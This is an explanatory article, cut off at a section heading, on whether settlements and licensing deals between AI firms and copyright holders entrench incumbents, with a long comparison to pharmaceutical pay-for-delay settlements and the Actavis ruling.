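# When deals between AI firms and powerful stakeholders entrench incumbents instead of constraining them

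## How a deal between two parties can harm people outside it

Publishers, authors and record labels sue AI companies for copying their work. Rivals, US state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers), unions, campaign groups and families who blame a chatbot for a death or injury put pressure on them in other ways. Many of these disputes end in a deal, such as a settlement, a licence to use someone's work or a business partnership. A deal can hold the company to account, but it can also leave the company better protected than before and harm smaller competitors and the public, who had no part in the bargaining.

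The copyright disputes of 2025 show why someone might suspect this. AI companies argued in American courts that they could train their models on copyrighted work without permission under fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. Meanwhile, the industry was also making deals to get permission. Stability AI, which makes image generators and was defending a suit by visual artists, announced alliances with Universal Music Group in October and Warner Music Group in November. In May, Amazon took a licence from The New York Times, which was then suing OpenAI and Microsoft for training without one. In a court brief, Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, cites all three deals as signs of a healthy market in training licences.

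The sellers had not sued the buyers, so the payments settled no lawsuit, and they gave plaintiffs in other lawsuits something to cite. In *Anticompetitive Acquiescence*, two law professors, Lemley and Noti-Victor (2026), think part of the explanation is that a firm may accept a cost it could have avoided if the same cost will hurt its competitors more. They have in mind an incumbent, a firm already established in its market, and the competitors hurt most are entrants, smaller or newer firms that compete with it or would like to. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in pending cases, as the two professors disclose in a shorter version of the argument, and both companies would gain from the broad fair use ruling he recommends.

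### Why judges like settlements

A settlement is an agreement that ends a legal dispute without a court deciding who was right. The defendant usually pays something or promises to change something, and in return the other side signs a release, which states the claims it gives up. An author who releases only claims over past copying can sue again over the next model. If she also gives up claims over future copying, she has in effect granted a licence. A licence signed before anyone sues removes much the same threat of a lawsuit, so it makes sense to study settlements and licences together.

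There are usually strong reasons to settle a lawsuit. Trials are expensive, and courts could not hold many more of them. Lemley and Noti-Victor put the share of filed civil cases that reach a trial verdict at under 3 percent. A settlement also gives both sides certainty, which is valuable even to a defendant with good arguments, since it could still lose. The injured party gets money now instead of waiting through years of appeals that may leave it with nothing. Copyright owners have exclusive rights partly so that they will bargain with people who want to use their work, so a signed licence seems to be what copyright law is meant to produce.

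All of this assumes that a deal affects only the people who sign it, which is nearly true when two neighbours split the difference over a fence. The best-known critique of settlement, Fiss's *Against Settlement* (1984), mostly leaves that assumption unchallenged. It denies that settlement is preferable to judgment as a general practice, and later critics have worried mainly that rich parties can press poor ones into bad bargains. An AI licence may create a different problem, because both sides can be rich, well advised and happy with the result while people outside the deal are harmed.

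### How outsiders pay

In the crudest kind of harmful deal, a firm pays a competitor to stay out of the market. In pay-for-delay settlements, for example, a drug maker pays a rival that has challenged its patent, and the rival delays selling its cheaper version. Patients, who had no part in the suit, pay the higher price in the meantime.

Settlements can also keep evidence hidden. A company that has found an old publication proving a patent invalid can settle on good terms and keep quiet about it, so the next company the patent owner sues has to find the publication again or pay. In AI cases the hidden evidence would be internal records, many of which have already come to light in the news publishers' suit against OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations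 produced in the case and found 24 that reproduced the publishers' articles word for word. The plaintiffs' own experts, by OpenAI's account, found rates at least as low. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July, however, that the publishers had asked the judge to punish OpenAI for withholding training data and chat logs. An early settlement would have kept both the logs and the dispute over them private, and a startup facing a similar suit could not have cited the figures.

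Third, when a deal ends a dispute, outsiders lose the ruling a court might have issued. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued a small legal-research company named Ross Intelligence, and the case reached a federal appeals court. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the court upheld the ruling for Thomson Reuters in September 2026. The judges were careful to say that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Anyone who trains a model can now read the opinion and plan around it. Such a ruling also helps outsiders by binding large firms as well as small ones, though it can go against new entrants, as it did against Ross.

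Finally, a private arrangement can become the rule for everyone. In tax law, for example, a company may ask the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, for a letter saying how the rules apply to its plans. Keyport Life, an insurer, asked whether certain life insurance policies could invest in hedge funds and still grow tax free, and the agency said no. Although the letter applied only to Keyport, its competitors, some of them larger, were already selling such policies and essentially had to unwind them. Lemley and Noti-Victor fear that training licences will work in a similar way, with a few voluntary purchases becoming the evidence that everyone must buy them.

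### Who can challenge an AI firm, and what they can trade

A challenger is any party that can hurt an AI firm's business or limit what it does. Copyright owners can sue for damages and withhold material that is not on the open web. Rivals can enter the firm's market, hire away its staff or, if they run data centres, refuse to sell it computing power. Attorneys general and other public authorities can demand internal documents, seek penalties, ask a court to order product changes and, in some cases, hold up a transaction that needs their consent. Unions can strike, or bargain for limits on AI in the contracts of workers whose jobs it might replace. Campaign groups usually have only publicity, lobbying and votes, though these can be enough to stop a building project or pass a law. Injured families can claim damages and question a company's engineers under oath in front of a jury.

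Copyright owners are the most numerous group in court. Lemley and Noti-Victor counted more than thirty pending suits over AI training in 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), which covers all copyright suits against AI companies, listed 138 as of 29 August 2026. Not all the plaintiffs are large. Copyhype (2026) noted in June that nearly 400 local newspapers had together sued OpenAI and Microsoft through a law firm that a former New Jersey attorney general had set up that year.

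Each of these parties can also agree to stop challenging an AI firm, and the firm may pay well for that. Sometimes the payment comes from a shared rent, which is profit above the competitive level that the firm keeps only because the challenge ended and that it divides with the challenger. Suppose a developer alone in its market earns $100 million a year and would earn $40 million if a rival entered. If it pays the rival $30 million a year to stay out, the two split the $60 million that competition would have taken away, and customers fund it through higher prices. Rights holders can also collect a shared rent if the fee they charge an incumbent helps keep out entrants who cannot afford it.

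### Fair use, and the price of losing

Whether a developer needs a licence depends on fair use. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, a fair use is not an infringement, and judges must consider four factors in deciding whether a use is fair (University of Iowa, *17 U.S.C. §107. Limitations on exclusive rights*). OpenAI's dispute with a group of novelists and other book authors, now before a New York court, shows how each factor works.

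Judges first consider the purpose and character of the use, and they favor copying that does something new with the work (lawyers call it "transformative"). OpenAI (2026) argues that training extracts patterns of language from books and does not offer the books to readers. Judges then consider the nature of the work, since a novel has more protection than a table of facts, and the amount copied. OpenAI accepts for argument's sake that it used whole books, but says what matters is how much reaches the public. The authors' expert made more than 5.3 million attempts to draw their text out of ChatGPT and got three passages longer than 300 words. The longest was 1,899 words, about 0.6 percent of *A Game of Thrones*.

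The fourth is the market-effect factor, which concerns how the use affects the potential market for the work or its value. Lemley and Noti-Victor consider it the most important now, and it is the factor that deals can affect. Authors can claim that readers will use the chatbot's output in place of the book, that a flood of machine-written books will reduce their sales (a theory called dilution), or that they lost the fee a developer would have paid for a licence. If judges accept this last harm, every licence a developer buys makes it easier for the next plaintiff to show that a market exists and that someone has shut them out of it.

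OpenAI calls the licensing argument circular because any fair use deprives the owner of a fee that the owner could have charged if the use were not fair, so the lost fee cannot determine whether the use was fair. The two California judges who ruled on training large language models in 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both refused to count such fees. But federal courts in New York follow their own appeals court, which has counted lost licence fees where the market is "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed." Lemley and Noti-Victor write as if the legality of training already depended in significant part on a licensing market. The New York cases could come out that way. OpenAI's lawyers evidently take that possibility seriously, since they predict in a footnote to their brief that the authors suing the company will bring up its "commercial partnerships."

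Losing would be expensive because a copyright owner can claim statutory damages, which are set by law, in place of proven losses. They range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Damages—Statutory Damages*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, an owner can collect without adequate evidence of any loss. Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier for offering statutory damages, and complain that judges have little guidance on how much to award within the range.

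Statutory damages suit a case against someone who pirated a dozen films, but they produce absurd totals when applied to a training set. For one million eligible works, damages start at $750 million and reach $150 billion if a jury finds that all the infringement was wilful. Eligibility limits the total, because an owner generally qualifies only by registering the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication, and most of what is on the internet has never been registered. Lemley and Noti-Victor still expect a class of eligible works in the millions and damages of many billions of dollars. A developer might also have to discard its models and start again.

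A firm can settle a case it expects to win without intending to harm its competitors. If it faces a one-in-fifty chance of a $150 billion judgment, its expected loss is $3 billion, so settling for half that saves money on average. Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies, after the judge in *Bartz* had found that the training itself was fair use but building a library from pirated books was not. The Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* compares that sum with a company valuation of $965 billion. The settlement is about 0.16 percent of that valuation, but most startups could not have paid it.

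Prudence is a weaker explanation for the licences from owners who had not sued, since those deals left the large cases running. But the deals may still have an innocent explanation, because a licence may buy things that fair use does not, such as paywalled material or permission to show users whole passages. Lemley and Noti-Victor admit that an anticompetitive motive is hard to establish even where the deals have an anticompetitive effect.

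### What antitrust law asks

Antitrust law is the obvious place to look for a remedy. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A firm that raises its own prices without an agreement does not break this rule, though a separate rule covers monopolies. A violation usually also requires market power, the ability to profitably hold prices above the competitive level.

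Judges condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, such as price fixing between competitors. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The plaintiff must first show harm, such as higher prices or less choice in a market where the firms have power. The defendants may answer by showing that the agreement has a legitimate benefit. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. If that fails, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

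A training licence fits this scheme poorly. The publisher is selling to the developer, and nearly every contract between a seller and a buyer gives both some advantage over others. Lemley and Noti-Victor doubt that antitrust law can reach most such deals without evidence of something more, such as collusion. If many developers and publishers sign individually sensible contracts, and courts then treat those contracts as proof that everyone must pay for a licence, entrants are worse off, but there may be no unlawful agreement to challenge.

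It is better to ask first what effects a deal has, and then whether it is legal. A deal constrains an AI firm if it changes the firm's conduct or compensates the people it harmed. It entrenches the firm if it protects it from competition or scrutiny. A deal, or even a single clause, can do both. The media company Viacom sued YouTube over pirated clips, lost on the main issues and then settled on confidential terms. YouTube nonetheless runs an automatic filter, ContentID, that the copyright statute does not require and that met one of the film and music companies' main demands. By 2016 copyright owners had received more than $2 billion in compensation through it. But the filter cost about $100 million to build, and a startup that hosts video without one risks a lawsuit. The filter therefore had the effect of keeping competitors out, though Lemley and Noti-Victor do not think YouTube built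 it merely for that purpose.

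## Theory: when a firm and its challenger both gain by ending the challenge

An established drug maker can reduce competition by paying a rival to promise to stay out of the market for a while. YouTube's filter can also reduce competition, but without any promise from competing sites, because YouTube took on an expense they could not match. This difference matters for AI deals because most of the people suing AI firms were never going to compete with them.

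### Paying the challenger to stop

Suppose a drug earns its maker $100 million a year as long as nobody else sells it. A rival has a cheaper copy ready. If the rival starts selling, the maker earns $30 million a year and the rival earns $20 million. The maker's patent has ten years left, the rival says the patent is invalid, and both companies think a court is as likely to uphold it as to strike it down. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the court rules immediately, litigation costs nothing, and a dollar in ten years is worth the same as a dollar now.

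If they go to court, the maker gets either 1,000 or 300, an average of 650, and the rival gets either nothing or 200, an average of 100. If they settle and the rival agrees to stay out for all ten years, the maker earns 1,000 for certain, before paying the rival. Any payment above 100 leaves the rival better off than a trial would, and any payment below 350 leaves the maker better off. With a payment of 225, each gains 125.

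That extra 250 comes from the people who buy the drug. A trial would have given them five years of competition on average, and the settlement gives them none. Buyers normally lose more than the two firms gain, because some people go without the drug at the higher price.

A weaker patent makes the deal more attractive. If the court would uphold the patent only one time in ten, a trial is worth 550 to the two companies together, while the settlement is still worth 1,000. Elhauge and Krueger (2012) argue that, unless antitrust liability deters them, the parties always have an incentive to delay the rival's entry until the patent expires, however weak the patent is.

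The economist Carl Shapiro considers a patent a partial property right, because it guarantees only the right to sue, and the owner may lose. In his view, someone whose patent has a 50 percent chance of surviving is not entitled to the profits of someone whose patent is certain to survive. He therefore rejects the argument the maker could offer that a ten-year settlement takes nothing from anyone because its patent has ten years left.

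### Shapiro's benchmark

From this idea, Shapiro (2003), in *Antitrust Limits to Patent Settlements*, derives the rule that a settlement must leave consumers at least as well off as continued litigation would have. In the drug example, the companies could therefore agree that the rival will enter after five years or sooner. An earlier working paper, Shapiro (2001), gives the general formula. If the trial would take two years and the rival would wait for the result, the latest acceptable entry date is year six, the two years of waiting plus half of the remaining eight.

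With entry at year five and no payment, the maker earns 650 and the rival 100, which is what they expected from a trial, so settling saves them only their legal costs. To gain more, they have to delay entry past year five. Each extra year of delay earns the maker 70 and costs the rival 20, so both gain if the maker pays the rival between 20 and 70 for each year. This is why Shapiro treats a bare cash payment from the patent owner to the challenger, if it exceeds the legal costs saved, as a clear signal that the settlement is probably anticompetitive.

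A payment to the rival does not prove that a deal harms buyers. A risk-averse maker with equal chances of earning 1,000 or 300 might pay the rival 30 to accept entry at year five, and buyers would lose nothing. If the two sides know different things about the market, a payment can also help them reach a deal they would otherwise miss.

The benchmark also leaves the companies plenty of room to settle. Suppose people would take 100 pills if they were free and none at a price of 100, with demand falling in a straight line between, and pills cost nothing to make. A monopolist would charge 50, while two companies selling identical pills would compete the price down to zero. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average price is 25. Buyers would be just as well off with a guaranteed price of about 21, because they take twice as many pills at zero as at 50, so the low price helps them more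 than the average suggests. At 21, the companies' combined profit would be higher than their expected profit without a settlement, by about a sixth of what a monopolist would earn. They can reach that price by having the rival sell under licence and pay the maker a royalty of 21 a pill.

A licence can also be abused. A royalty of 50 would return the price to the monopoly level, and the maker could pay the rival a lump sum to cooperate. The agreement would look like an ordinary licence except for the clause containing that payment.

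Hovenkamp's *Antitrust Law and Patent Settlement Design* describes Shapiro's comparison as now widely accepted, but the comparison is hard to use in court. Someone challenging the settlement has to offer evidence of how the unfinished patent case would have ended, so the antitrust court has to judge a hypothetical patent trial as well. American courts have struggled with this in drug cases.

Shapiro says in a footnote that virtually all of his analysis applies to copyright as well. It applies directly when an AI firm pays someone who might have built a competing product, but it does not explain why an AI firm would pay a newspaper. No newspaper is about to release a rival chatbot, so settling with one removes no competitor from the market. Any harm to competition would have to come from the settlement's effect on companies that are not part of it.

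### Raising rivals' costs

An expense can raise a firm's profits if it falls harder on the firm's competitors. Suppose a large company sells its product for 10, and each unit costs it 6 to make. A new rule adds 1 to its unit cost and 3 to the unit cost of its small competitors. The competitors produce less and the market price rises to 12. The large company now earns 5 per unit instead of 4, so it can benefit from the rule even if it opposes it in public.

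Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing is expensive and pays only if the competitors leave and stay away. Higher costs make competitors cut output, so the large firm can profit immediately, even if nobody leaves the market. One of their examples is an industry-wide wage contract that raised costs more for small, labour-intensive firms than for large firms that relied on machinery, although the large firms paid the higher wages too. The strategy pays when it raises the market price by more than it raises the large firm's own average cost.

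Many useful things raise competitors' costs, including safety rules and better products, so the theory needs limits if it is to be a legal test. Krattenmaker and Salop's *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986) proposed two questions. Does the conduct unavoidably and significantly raise competitors' costs? If so, can the firm then charge more than the competitive price? Their standard example, in *Exclusion and Antitrust*, is the aluminium producer Alcoa, which in 1914 allegedly paid electric utilities to withhold power from other aluminium makers, without buying any power from those utilities itself. The answer to the first question would be no if the competitors could have bought power elsewhere at the same price, and to the second if imports or stainless steel had kept aluminium cheap.

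Critics asked why a supplier would agree to lose customers. Krattenmaker and Salop answer that the supplier often loses little. The utilities could still sell to steelmakers, car plants and cities, so Alcoa needed to pay them only a small premium, which it could fund from its higher prices. A different reply, hosted by the Cato Institute, is that the problem is real but ordinary antitrust law already deals with it. Its example is the railroads that gave Standard Oil a rebate even on oil its competitors shipped, which courts today would condemn outright as price fixing.

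An AI training licence is not much like Alcoa's contracts or the railroads' rebates. Krattenmaker and Salop analysed only contracts in which the supplier agrees to refuse the buyer's competitors or charge them more. An ordinary licence contains no such promise, so a newspaper that has licensed its archive to one developer can license it to others. The licence raises an entrant's costs only if a judge later treats it as evidence that everyone should pay.

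### When a licence pays for itself

Lemley and Noti-Victor base their account of AI licensing on that last step. OpenAI and a few others trained their models first and were asked for money afterwards. If their licences persuade courts that a market for training data exists, later developers will have to pay before they can start. An incumbent may then pay more than if it had won on fair use, but still less than later developers.

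Companies sometimes reason this way. Elon Musk backed the repeal of electric vehicle subsidies even though Tesla's customers received them. He said that "it will only help Tesla", because smaller carmakers would suffer more.

An example shows when an AI licence would work the same way. An incumbent earns 100 if no entrant appears and 60 if one does. A licence for training data costs 15, which the incumbent can afford and the entrant cannot. If the fair use question goes to court, AI developers win with probability 0.8, and then nobody needs a licence. If the incumbent buys a licence instead, there is a probability q that courts come to require one from everybody.

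| What the incumbent does | Does the entrant come in? | What the incumbent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Fights and wins | Yes | 60 |
| Fights and loses | No | 85 |
| Buys a licence, which becomes binding on rivals | No | 85 |
| Buys a licence, which does not | Yes | 45 |

Going to court is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 85, or 65, to the incumbent, and buying the licence is worth 45 + 40q, where q is the chance that the licence binds its competitors. Buying is therefore better only if q is more than 0.5, so an incumbent that puts the chance at one in three should go to court.

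The incumbent does better by losing in court than by winning, because a victory for fair use saves it 15 but also lets the entrant in, which costs it 40. Lemley and Noti-Victor describe the same problem with bad patents, where the company that gets one struck down bears the whole cost and its competitors share the benefit.

The data owner also gains, because it could expect only 3 from a trial (a 20 percent chance of collecting 15). Counting both sides, a deal is worth making once q passes 0.2, provided the fee is low enough. At q = 0.3, any fee between 3 and 7 leaves both the owner and the incumbent better off than a trial. But the entrant might also be able to pay 7. To keep the entrant out, the price that courts and competitors see has to be high while the incumbent's real cost is low. According to Lemley and Noti-Victor, some patent owners already do something like this by signing licences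 with a high stated royalty and a tiny actual payment. Most AI licences are confidential, so a similar arrangement would be hard to spot.

Suppose that losing in court would also cost the incumbent 100 in damages for past copying. Fighting is now worth only 45, and a licence that includes a release for that copying is worth buying at any q above zero, so the incumbent would buy it almost regardless of the entrant.

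But the licences that Lemley and Noti-Victor find puzzling did not settle any lawsuit. They make the incumbent more likely to lose its pending cases, and with damages of 100 a loss leaves it with minus 15, so excluding the entrant is not worth the risk. Lemley and Noti-Victor say that existing developers are now large and profitable enough to cover payments for past use. That is plausible for a settlement the size of Anthropic's, but much less so for the judgments of many billions that they warn about. Their theory fits best where a developer has already paid to settle claims over past use, or expects its own cases to finish before the licences count against it.

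### Would the entrant really be shut out?

The example also assumes that a binding licence keeps the entrant out. Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, doubts this because content owners have little reason to sue small AI startups that have no money. If nobody enforces the rule against entrants, q would be close to zero in practice, whatever the courts decide. Whether owners do sue small developers is a question for the lawsuit data. In theory, though, a startup that succeeds will have money, and its investors can foresee that this would make it worth suing. Lemley and Noti-Victor use the antitrust scholar Doni Bloomfield's idea that raising a rival's risk can hurt competition even if its costs stay the same. An investor who would back a startup with an 80 percent chance of winning on fair use might not back it at 50 percent.

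The price of data may also be less of an obstacle than the example suggests. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that access to data does not currently keep companies out of generative AI, because developers can get training data from open collections or buy it. But most developers have not had to license the open web so far, and the fear is that licensing will change the market. Sag (2025) argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that it cannot change the market much, because deals are possible only with large, concentrated owners and could never supply as much text as the best models need. If he is right, even incumbents could not comply with a court ruling that required a licence for everything. A narrower rule, covering only news archives or recorded music, is easier to imagine and would cost an entrant less.

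Whether licensing fees keep an entrant out depends largely on how data owners charge. Suppose the entrant would earn 12 before paying for data. A flat fee of 15 would keep it out, but a fee of 15 percent of earnings would cost it only 1.80 and let it enter. Christian Peukert warns in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (ProMarket, 2025) that both AI and content production will consolidate unless access is non-discriminatory. But even equal terms could exclude an entrant if every firm paid the same flat fee.

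### Innocent reasons to buy a licence

A developer can buy a steady supply of new material, as well as paywalled articles and the right to show users whole passages. Brookings' *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths in the AI Content Licensing Market* points out that AI systems need a continuous supply of good human writing to remain useful. A newspaper can keep sending each day's articles in a clean format, with corrections. In the example above, if the licensed material added 30 to the incumbent's earnings, the licence would be worth buying even if q were zero. Buying would be worth 75, compared with 71 for fighting, which includes the chance that the incumbent loses and has to license the material anyway.

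Firms also make these deals because they fear losing. Digiday, a trade publication, suggested that licensing by Meta and others is probably meant in part to reduce future legal risk. A risk-averse firm, one that will give up some expected profit to avoid a disaster, may pay far more than its lawyers' estimate of the odds would justify. Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that certainty has some value but think businesses overstate how much they want it, since companies that ask for clear rules tend to be very upset when they get one they dislike.

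Some payments may buy goodwill. AI developers want politicians and the public to think well of them, and a cheque to a struggling newspaper costs little compared with their other spending. Unlike the other reasons, goodwill also explains why a developer would announce a deal but keep its terms secret. But a plaintiff can cite the announcement in court even though the terms are secret, so it fits the hostile explanation just as well.

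These motives can all be present in one contract. Lemley and Noti-Victor concede that fair use for training is an uncertain question, and that harm to competitors may be a bonus in a deal the firm would have signed anyway. They add that the bonus can affect the price. The incumbent that faces damages of 100 would pay up to 15 for a licence that settles the matter and does nothing to the entrant. If the licence had an even chance of shutting the entrant out, it would pay up to 35. An outsider who knew what the data was worth and what the lawsuit threatened could look for that difference in the price. Some terms are better evidence of motive than the price is. It is hard to explain why a company that wins a case would then agree to ask the court to erase the ruling, unless the other side paid it or it wants its competitors to fight the same case again.

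Lemley has his own interests here. Besides his current work for Anthropic and Stability AI, he has represented Meta in AI cases, and he represented Google when authors and publishers sued it for scanning books. He defended Google's proposed settlement on antitrust grounds at the time. He and Noti-Victor now use that settlement as an example of the danger, though they still describe it as a reasonable compromise given what Google stood to lose. Lemley's interests don't make the argument wrong, and readers can check its logic themselves. His interests matter more where the two rely on experience that nobody else can check.

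It is hard to tell how often companies behave this way. Lemley and Noti-Victor write that patent defendants sometimes find proof that a patent is invalid and then settle quietly. They say secrecy makes the practice hard to count, but that in their experience it is quite common. Lemley has litigated patents for more than thirty years, so his impression carries some weight, but it comes from one career. The same secrecy applies to AI licences, and there has been less time to form an impression of them. A model with invented numbers can show that a licence might pay for itself by excluding rivals, but not how often real licences do so. Drug companies, by contrast, have to report their patent settlements to the Federal Trade Commission, so the agency has been able to count them.

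## Drug patent settlements: the schemes, the court ruling and the measured cost

Congress wrote the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 to bring cheap drugs to market sooner. The law gives makers of generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of brand-name medicines, a quick route to approval, and it rewards only the first one to challenge a patent. American brand-name drug makers started paying rivals to stay off the market, since paying off the first challenger removes most of the threat of generic competition.

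### How a generic drug reaches the market

A company with a new drug must put it through long, expensive tests before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve it, and must tell the agency which patents cover it. A generic maker can rely on those tests and file a shorter application showing that its copy has the same active ingredient and acts the same way in the body. If a patent is still in force, the generic maker can ask to start selling when it expires, or it can certify that the patent is invalid or that its copy does not infringe. Lawyers call this certification a paragraph IV challenge.

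The statute counts the certification itself as infringement, so the brand-name maker can sue before the generic maker has sold anything. If the brand-name maker sues within 45 days, the FDA usually has to withhold approval for 30 months while they litigate. A generic maker that has sold nothing owes no damages, and it normally has no claim for money against the brand-name maker either, so the dispute is only over whether the generic maker may enter the market.

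The FDA rewards the first firm to file such a challenge by keeping other challengers off the market for 180 days after that firm starts selling. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc* (2013), the main ruling on pay-for-delay, the Supreme Court noted that this period can be worth several hundred million dollars. Without a reward, few firms would pay to defeat a bad patent when their competitors would also benefit.

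But the 180 days do not begin until the first challenger sells its drug. If that firm agrees to wait six years, later challengers generally have to wait six years plus another 180 days. *Pay-for-Delay* (2010), a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff study of the settlements that drug makers had reported to the agency, called this a "cork in the bottle". Of the 66 deals in which a brand-name maker gave something to a generic maker that agreed to wait, 51 were with the first challenger.

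A later challenger has little to gain from fighting on alone. It faces its own 30-month wait, and if it wins, it opens the market to everybody and gets no exclusive period. Many later challengers settle without being paid. According to the FTC's *Agreements Filed with the Federal Trade Commission* (2013), there had been 44 drugs since 2004 on which the brand-name maker made a potential pay-for-delay deal and then settled with at least one more generic maker without paying it. On one drug, nine firms settled without payment after an earlier rival's deal.

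The first challenger loses its exclusive period in circumstances listed in the statute, which can open the market to other generic makers. Most settlements also let the settling generic maker start selling early if another firm enters the market first. This discourages the next challenger, even though it sounds like a protection for patients, because a firm that spends millions defeating the patent may have to compete with the settling firm from its first day of sales.

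Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, shows how one generic maker can hold up the others. Ranbaxy, an Indian company, was the first to challenge Pfizer's patents, in 2002, and a later settlement allowed it to launch on 30 November 2011. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *In re Lipitor Antitrust Litigation* (2026), the FDA meanwhile found that Ranbaxy had submitted untrue statements in data from one of its plants, and it stopped reviewing the application. Other generic makers had to wait for a firm that might never get approval. The FDA then rushed the review and approved Ranbaxy's copy on the day the settlement allowed it to launch.

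### The AndroGel payments and the Supreme Court

Solvay sold AndroGel, a testosterone gel, and obtained a patent on it in 2003. Actavis was the first to challenge the patent. Paddock followed, and Par shared Paddock's legal costs. The FDA approved Actavis's generic version, but in 2006 all the companies settled. Actavis promised to keep its generic off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and to promote AndroGel to urologists.

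Solvay agreed to pay $12 million to Paddock, $60 million to Par and an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year to Actavis for nine years. Actavis alone could expect $171 million to $270 million in total. The companies said the payments were for marketing and other services. The FTC thought the services were worth little and sued in 2009.

Two lower courts threw the case out. The appeals court reasoned that a valid patent would have let Solvay keep its rivals out until 2021, so a settlement that let them in earlier harmed no one. Shapiro rejects this argument, as did five of the eight justices who took part. Justice Breyer wrote for them that an invalid patent gives its owner no right to exclude anyone. The patent lawsuit would have tested Solvay's patent, and the FTC alleged that Solvay paid to end it.

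The appeals court also worried that, to judge the settlement, an antitrust court might have to hold the patent trial that the companies had avoided. Breyer answered with five considerations, and later courts have relied most on the one about the size of the payment. A company with a strong patent has little reason to pay a fortune to a challenger who will probably lose. If a payment is large and nothing else explains it, Breyer wrote, its size is "a workable surrogate for a patent's weakness", and the court can avoid ruling on the patent itself. That removed much of the difficulty of using Shapiro's benchmark, which depends on how the unfinished patent case would have ended.

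His other considerations support this one. Such payments can do harm by keeping the price at the monopoly level and splitting the profit between the two companies. Some brand-name makers have paid challengers more than the challengers could have earned by winning, which an ordinary compromise would not explain. At least some of the payments will have no good justification. The paying company probably has market power, since a firm without it would have no reason to spend so much to keep others out. Companies can still settle without a payment by agreeing to let the challenger enter the market before the patent expires.

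The FTC had asked the justices to go further, by presuming that such deals are unlawful and making the companies prove otherwise. Breyer refused, because a payment may be no more than the legal costs that the settlement saves, or may buy real services at a fair price. Whether it harms competition depends on its size, how it compares with those costs and what else it paid for. Courts therefore apply the rule of reason, and the FTC has to prove its case, though Breyer added that judges can vary the amount of proof they require with the circumstances.

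Chief Justice Roberts dissented, joined by two colleagues. He pointed out that every patent is uncertain until a court has tested it. He argued that an owner who pays a competitor to respect a patent gains nothing beyond what the patent already grants, and that a patent court should decide whether the patent is valid. He also predicted that the ruling would discourage settlements, which can be checked against the FTC's later counts.

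### Paying without cash

A brand-name drug maker can compensate a rival without sending it money by promising not to sell an authorized generic, which is the maker's own drug in a plain package at a generic price. Without that promise, the maker could sell one even during the 180 days when the FDA keeps other generics out. If the first challenger would earn $200 million in those six months as the only generic seller, but $100 million if the brand-name maker competed with it, the promise is worth $100 million to the challenger. Buyers wait longer for the generic and then pay more for it when it arrives. In the year to September 2012, 19 of the 40 possible pay-for-delay deals reported to the FTC contained such a promise.

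A side contract can also be a way to pay a generic maker to delay competition, if the brand-name maker overpays for what it buys. Forest Laboratories, which sold the blood-pressure drug Bystolic, settled with seven generic makers and signed a separate business deal with each at about the same time. Purchasers of the drug sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they had not given enough reason to think the payments exceeded the fair value of what Forest received. Outsiders who bring such a case have to show what a marketing or supply contract between two other companies was worth, usually before seeing any internal documents.

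Judges have mostly been willing to apply *Actavis* to payments other than cash. Lemley and Noti-Victor cite appeals courts in Boston and Philadelphia that did so. The FTC ruled against Impax, a generic maker whose settlement combined a large payment with a promise of no authorized generic, and an appeals court upheld the decision.

Newer terms are harder to interpret. In some settlements, the generic maker pays the brand-name maker a royalty that shrinks or disappears if the brand-name maker launches its own generic. This gives the brand-name maker a reason not to launch one, even if it hasn't promised not to. Other settlements limit how much the generic maker may sell. A firm that can sell only a small quantity has little reason to cut its price, so both companies can keep charging nearly the monopoly price. FTC staff found 23 agreements with such limits, covering eight drugs, among those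 filed between late 2017 and September 2021.

Revlimid, a cancer drug, is now the main test of arrangements like these. Insurers and hospitals say that Celgene, which owned the patents, delayed cheap copies by letting generic makers share the market at especially high prices. In September, the judge in *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 2026) refused to dismiss those claims and treated the higher price on each unit as a possible form of payment. At that stage he had to assume that the allegations were true.

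Judges have also let claims over much smaller sums go forward. Bloomberg Law's *Drugmakers Fail to Shed Collusion Claims From Walgreens, Kroger* (2026) covers a case in which retailers say Takeda paid a rival $9.5 million to hold back a generic version of Dexilant, a heartburn drug. A payment of that size might not exceed the legal costs the settlement saved.

In 2019, California's legislature adopted the presumption that the Supreme Court had refused. The statute was the first explicit state ban, according to pharmaphorum's *Gilead, Teva cleared in $3.6bn 'pay-for-delay' trial*. Courts must presume that a settlement is anticompetitive if the generic maker receives anything of value and agrees to limit or postpone its sales. The companies can rebut this by showing that the payment was a fair price for something else, or that the deal helps competition more than it harms it. A federal judge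 has since barred the state from enforcing the law against settlements made outside California, so drug companies can easily avoid it by signing elsewhere.

### Why buyers usually lost

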